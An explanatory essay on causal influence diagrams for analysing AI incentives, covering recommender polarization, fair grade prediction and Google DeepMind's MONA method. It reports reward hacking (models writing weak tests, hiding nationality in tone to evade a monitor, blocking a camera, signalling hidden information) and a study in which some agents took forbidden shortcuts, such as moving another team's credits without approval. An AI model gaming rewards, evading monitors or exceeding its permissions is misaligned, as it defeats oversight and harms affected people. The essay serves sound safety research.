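An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. The arrows can't form a loop.

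A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's action, perhaps partly at random, for each thing it might observe. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected total utility. The analysis assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, of which there may be several, and requires no information about how the agent works internally.

### Content recommendation

In the recommender example, the posts affect the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions affect the clicks. The designers want posts that suit each user's interests, but they don't want the system to make users more predictable by polarizing them.

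An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable is a way for it to affect its utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the exact definition by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy acts on the world only through the variable X, and the other acts in every other way. The incentive exists if, for some alternative decision d in the first copy and every optimal policy,

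E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

where both expected values take account of what the agent has observed.

Suppose a recommender must show a user either two calm posts or two angry ones. The user has a 30 percent chance of clicking on each calm post. The first angry post has only a 25 percent chance of a click, but it makes the user angrier, which raises the chance for the second to 50 percent. The angry posts are therefore optimal, with 0.75 expected clicks compared to 0.6 for the calm ones. If the recommender showed the angry posts but the user had the opinions they would have had after calm ones, expected clicks would fall to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This differs from 0.75, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

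The graphical test is much quicker. A diagram allows this incentive on X if and only if someone can follow the arrows from the decision to X and on to a utility node. Here the path is

posts → opinions → clicks.

The designers can't stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can remove the second arrow by changing the objective. They train a separate model to predict what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions, and reward the recommender for predicted clicks. Two calm posts now earn 0.6 and two angry ones 0.5, so the recommender shows the calm posts. It still has an incentive to find posts the user likes, because they raise predicted clicks. The redesign fails if the predictions include the effect of earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate clicks on each post as if the user saw it alone.

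### Grade prediction

A policy *responds* to a variable if changing that variable from outside would, in some circumstances, change the decision. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. A response incentive can be good, as with a shutdown button, or bad, as with an applicant's race.

In the second example, a university rewards a model for predicting applicants' grades accurately. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, but not their race. By assumption, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and later grades. Gender affects none of these. The test has two steps:

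1. Delete any arrow into the decision from an observation that adds no useful information to the others.
2. Check whether someone can still follow the arrows from the variable to the decision.

Suppose applicants from one school earn an average grade of 70 and those from another earn 60, whatever their gender. Knowing an applicant's gender then doesn't improve the prediction, so we delete the arrow from gender to the predicted grade. The path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains. If an applicant would have attended the other school had her race been different, her predicted grade would also have been different.

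Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on race exists exactly when every optimal predictor violates *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that changing someone's race would not change the decision about them. A predictor could also treat men and women differently, but doing so would not make it more accurate.

Hiding the high school from the model removes the path but makes predictions less accurate. If equal numbers of applicants come from each school, the best remaining prediction is 65 for everyone. Knowing an applicant's race would now improve the predictions, so the unfairness can return if another input, such as a postcode, reveals race.

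### What the tests guarantee

Both tests are *sound* and *complete*. Soundness means that if a diagram fails the test, no system that fits the diagram has the incentive. Completeness means that if a diagram passes, at least one system that fits it has the incentive. So nobody can improve on these tests using the diagram alone.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, prove completeness for control incentives by building such a system. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, so the agent's choice of 0 or 1 becomes its utility. This shows that a path makes an incentive possible, not that any particular system has one. If angry posts had no effect on later clicks, the recommender's diagram could look the same even though the incentive was gone. A missing path is therefore much more informative than a path, provided the diagram is correct.

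### How the definitions changed

The first version of the theory used different concepts. Under the definitions in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), an agent has an *observation incentive* for anything it would do better by knowing, and an *intervention incentive* for anything it would do better by controlling.

A year later, Carey and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, pointed out that these definitions cover things the agent can't do. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about. A pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the altimeter were broken beyond repair. Such incentives would not help predict behaviour, as they were supposed to, so Carey and colleagues introduced response and control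 incentives, which apply only where the agent's decision can respond to a variable or influence it. The 2021 paper kept the older pair under the names economists and decision analysts already used, *value of information* and *value of control*.

This is a good example of deconfusion in progress. The 2019 definitions were exact enough for a one-sentence counterexample to refute them as predictors, and the researchers eventually separated four concepts that the word "incentive" had blurred together. The result also has some independent support. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner asked whether an agent would act differently if its decision had no effect on the variable, and Everitt and colleagues report that this leads to the same graphical test. Computability gained credibility from a similar agreement, though among many more definitions.

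The change was less clearly an improvement for fairness. Berkeley once admitted a higher proportion of male applicants than female applicants, mainly because women applied to more competitive departments. The 2019 paper describes two hypothetical universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, while the other uses the choice as a stand-in for gender because it wants fewer women. Only the second can have an observation incentive on gender. But gender affects the choice of department and both universities use that choice, so the newer test allows a response incentive on gender in both. The newer concept is better for predicting what a decision depends on, but the older one captures a difference in purpose that many people consider central to discrimination.

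### Designs that remove an incentive

The diagrams have helped researchers explain existing proposals as well as invent new ones. Stuart Armstrong, for example, had proposed a safeguard for a system that earns reward for accurate answers. If such a system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction true, so the system has an incentive to influence events through its answers. Armstrong suggested tossing a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. On tails, nobody reads it, and the system earns its reward once the truth is known. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues showed that each case removes a different arrow on the path from the answer through the world to the reward, so the system never has both a reason to influence events and a way to do it.

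Everitt and colleagues also credit the analysis with leading to *path-specific objectives*, which are meant to stop a recommender from benefiting by changing its users. Other researchers still use the notation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses it to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

The most thoroughly tested application is MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method from Google DeepMind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step reward hacking, such as flattering a user, from multi-step reward hacking, in which one action sets up an undeserved reward for another. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages multi-step hacking because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's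 estimate of its future usefulness. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In the diagram for ordinary training, paths run from each action through every later state and reward, but in MONA's diagram, nothing after the current step counts towards the action's utility. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent therefore has control incentives only on the current step's state, reward and approval. They describe the redesigned recommender of 2021 as a special case.

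In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward if it passed those tests. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct, but the program then earns 1 point on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests by 2 points to 1.6, while MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them. The actual models behaved similarly. After ordinary training, they wrote simple tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, they earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

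In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the rewritten text. The researchers set up the task so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality.

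The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice, while the MONA agent did not.

The protection disappeared when Farquhar and colleagues made approval depend on results. They had a frozen model complete the loan decision and scored the rewritten application by the outcome. The model that rewrote the application soon learned to pass hidden signals to the frozen one. A diagram of this arrangement would have shown the risk, because it contains a path from the rewritten text through the frozen model's decision to the approval.

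MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. A model can still write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, and it still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. It will also miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, such as the AlphaGo move that top players first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems still posed limited risks. The basic idea predates the diagrams, since Paul Christiano proposed approval-seeking agents in 2014. The diagram mainly contributed an exact account of which incentives MONA removes and which it leaves.

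### Do language models follow incentives?

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether AI agents take shortcuts that help them finish a task. Their experiment bears on the same kind of prediction, though it did not use influence diagrams. They gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can either request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 attempts.

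The models took the shortcut 86 times, or in 5.1 percent of attempts. The rate depended heavily on the version:

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 attempts |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
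| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Eighteen of the 86 shortcuts were permitted. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, models took the shortcut in only 2 percent of attempts.

The best evidence for incentive-based prediction is that the number fell from 17 to 1 when the shortcut stopped being useful. The shortcut was still permitted, so the models weren't simply trying everything the rules allowed. In a diagram, making the shortcut useless removes the path from it to success.

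It is harder to use the diagrams to explain why models took the shortcut nine times as often when the official route was blocked as when it was open. The shortcut leads to success in both versions, so the graphical test gives the same result for both. Ordinary expected utility easily explains the difference because it accounts for how much the shortcut adds, which the diagram omits and which is little when the official route already works.

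The result about stakes is also less surprising than it looks, because models in those versions could nearly always succeed by the official route, so even a very important task gave them little reason to break a rule. To find out whether stakes matter, researchers would have to raise them while the official route is blocked. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) likewise found that persuasive wording about incentives had no detectable effect in 240 runs, whereas changing the resources an agent received raised its success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 percent. But extra resources can help an agent whatever its motives, so that increase is weak evidence about incentives.

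The models also differed widely in the same situations. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17 percent of attempts and together accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the budget task's official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Incentives therefore helped predict when shortcuts became more common, but they predicted a given model's behaviour poorly. The experiment was small for such rare behaviour, and three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases.

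### Who draws the diagram

The soundness guarantee holds only if the arrows left out of the diagram are also absent in reality. Suppose the company behind the redesigned recommender retrains its click predictor every month on users' latest clicks. This adds a path from posts, through opinions and clicks, to the next predictor's predictions. If training rewards the recommender over several months, it again has an incentive to change users' opinions, although the diagram drawn at launch shows none. An agent may also find a route that nobody imagined. Players have discovered a sequence of moves that makes a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own score.

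The choice of nodes also matters, as it does for measures of goal-directedness. Carey and colleagues warn that finding no incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as its proxy. A recommender with no incentive to change users' opinions might still have an incentive to change their moods, with much the same effect on them.

Everitt and colleagues reply that many of the arrows follow directly from how developers design an agent and its objective. The 2019 paper adds that the analysis is simple enough to repeat for several possible diagrams. These replies are good for the parts of a system that developers build, but weaker for users, markets or courts.

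The single-agent tests can also fail when another part of the system adapts. In *actor-critic* training, one network chooses actions and another learns to score them. Everitt and colleagues point out that the first network behaves as if it had an incentive to control its surroundings, although the single-agent test finds no such incentive. This behavior comes partly from the second network, which keeps learning to predict the real rewards.

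### Agents that are not optimal

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that no real agent always follows an optimal policy. They argued that perfect rationality still indicates what agents are striving for, because it is the limit they approach as they become more intelligent.

A mistake during the MONA experiments shows how far trained models can be from that limit. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so a model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. After ordinary training, the model still hid nationality in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality, which affected what it tried during training. Its behaviour depended on its history as well as its reward. They likewise caution that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may have acquired other aims elsewhere.

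Training may also explain GPT-5.5's restraint in the budget task. Its developers presumably rewarded it for following rules as well as for finishing tasks, so a diagram with "task completed" as the only utility would be wrong. Incentive analysis is more reliable when developers study an objective they wrote themselves than when outsiders guess a finished model's objective.

Even an optimal agent can cause harm it has no incentive to cause. The definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes side effects by design, so the redesigned recommender could still polarize its users by accident. Someone who wants to prevent polarization would also have to measure it.

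### Nodes labelled "race" and "opinion"

A response incentive on race depends on what would happen if someone changed an applicant's race. In 1995 David Heckerman and Ross Shachter asked what it would mean to intervene to change a person's sex, and they wanted modellers to specify a decision that would bring the change about. If changing race means changing only the name on an application, the applicant's high school stays the same and so does her predicted grade. If it means changing her whole life from birth, she may attend a different school and get a different prediction. People who disagree about whether the prediction discriminates may be imagining different changes, and the diagram doesn't specify which one matters.

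Some researchers respond by labelling each path from race to the decision as fair or unfair. This lets them accept one influence of race and reject another, but someone still has to choose the labels. Carey and colleagues suggest a rule that would avoid the labels: a predictor has an unfair incentive only if it has both an observation incentive and a response incentive on race. They apply it to an imaginary predictor of car accidents. Race affects where people live, and their address affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. Under the rule, this predictor has no unfair incentive, because race would add nothing to a prediction that already uses the address. But the predictor would still assign some people a higher risk because of how accidents are recorded in their neighbourhood, and they could reasonably call that unfair.

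Everitt and colleagues say that people can take any definition of fairness and check whether every optimal policy violates it. They don't claim to have settled what fairness is. This answers part of the complaint about the formalism trap, because the definition is an input that people can replace. People can also argue about a particular arrow in a diagram, if they are allowed to see the diagram.

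The term "opinion" causes fewer problems, at least in the recommender. The designers don't have to decide which changes of opinion count as manipulation, because the new objective removes the incentive to cause any of them. It therefore also gives the recommender no incentive to correct a user's false belief about a vaccine. Whether the recommender should try to correct such beliefs depends on what recommenders are for, and its users are likely to disagree about that.
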